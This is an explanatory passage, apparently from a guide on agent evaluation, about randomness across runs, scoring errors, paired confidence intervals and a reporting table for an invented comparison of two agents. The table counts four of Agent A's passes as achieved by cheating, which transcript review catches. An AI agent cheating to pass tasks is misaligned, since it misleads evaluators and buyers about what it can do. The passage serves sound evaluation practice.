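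Even when two agents attempt the same tasks, one run of each agent is not enough to establish a small improvement. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 agent configurations ten times each on the same 500 coding tasks. Each configuration's best and worst overall scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, so a published gain of two or three points may be luck.

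Adding tasks or runs would not correct a scoring error. If A kept passing 8% of its runs by cheating, its raw score would still be 8 points too high on a test of 1,000 tasks, and the narrower interval would make the wrong result look more certain.

### A reporting table

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes a minimum standard for agent evaluations that includes the exact model and harness, separate counts for different kinds of success, repeated trials, costs and archived records. Zhu and colleagues add that a report should account for every assigned run and that nothing in it should depend on how the results turned out. The table below applies these ideas to the invented comparison. Its run limit, checkpoint scores and transcript arrangements are also invented.

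| Item | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Share of office tasks completed within the rules | Same |
| Rules fixed before the first run | Cheating fails; timeouts graded on end state; one replacement per infrastructure failure | Same |
| Set-up | Model version, reasoning setting, scaffold, tools and prompts | The same details for B |
| Run limit | Two hours of clock time, announced to the agent | Same |
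| Assigned runs | 50: 24 clean passes, 4 passes by cheating, 12 wrong answers, 6 timeouts (1 passing), 4 infrastructure failures | 50: 23 clean passes, 0 passes by cheating, 15 wrong answers, 10 timeouts (3 passing), 2 infrastructure failures |
| Score before transcript review | 56% | 46% |
| Runs re-scored | 4 lowered, 1 raised | 0 lowered, 3 raised |
| Score after review, with bounds for lost runs | 50–58% | 52–56% |
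| Replacement runs | 4, of which 2 passed | 2, both passed |
| Final full-completion rate | 54% | 56% |
| Final checkpoint score | 66% | 73% |
| Paired difference, B minus A | +2 points (95% interval −19 to +23; 10 tasks, 5 runs each) | |
| Transcripts | Public for six tasks; outside reviewers can read the rest | Same |

A reader who disagrees with a rule can recalculate the score from the counts. For example, someone who thinks timeouts should always fail can subtract one pass from A and three from B. The checkpoint scores suggest that B's failed runs got further than A's, but the seven-point gap does not measure how much more able B is, because the steps between checkpoints may not be equally hard. Costs belong in the report too, since a buyer choosing between two agents this close may prefer the cheaper one.

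The evaluator should report a confidence interval for the difference between the two agents' scores, not just for each score. A paired comparison can show a clear difference even when the separate intervals overlap, but readers who see the overlap often conclude that the agents are indistinguishable. The evaluator should also publish the task-by-task results so that others can make their own paired comparisons.

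Access to transcripts is the hardest item to provide in full. Publishing them lets outsiders check whether the four passes depended on cheating, but it can reveal the tasks and answers to future models. Letting outside reviewers read the transcripts privately avoids much of this risk, though readers then have to trust the reviewers. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting template, asks evaluators to state what limited publication or access and whether they ran any evaluations that they did not report. The second disclosure matters here because the table accounts for every run in this comparison but not for any earlier comparison that the evaluator left out.
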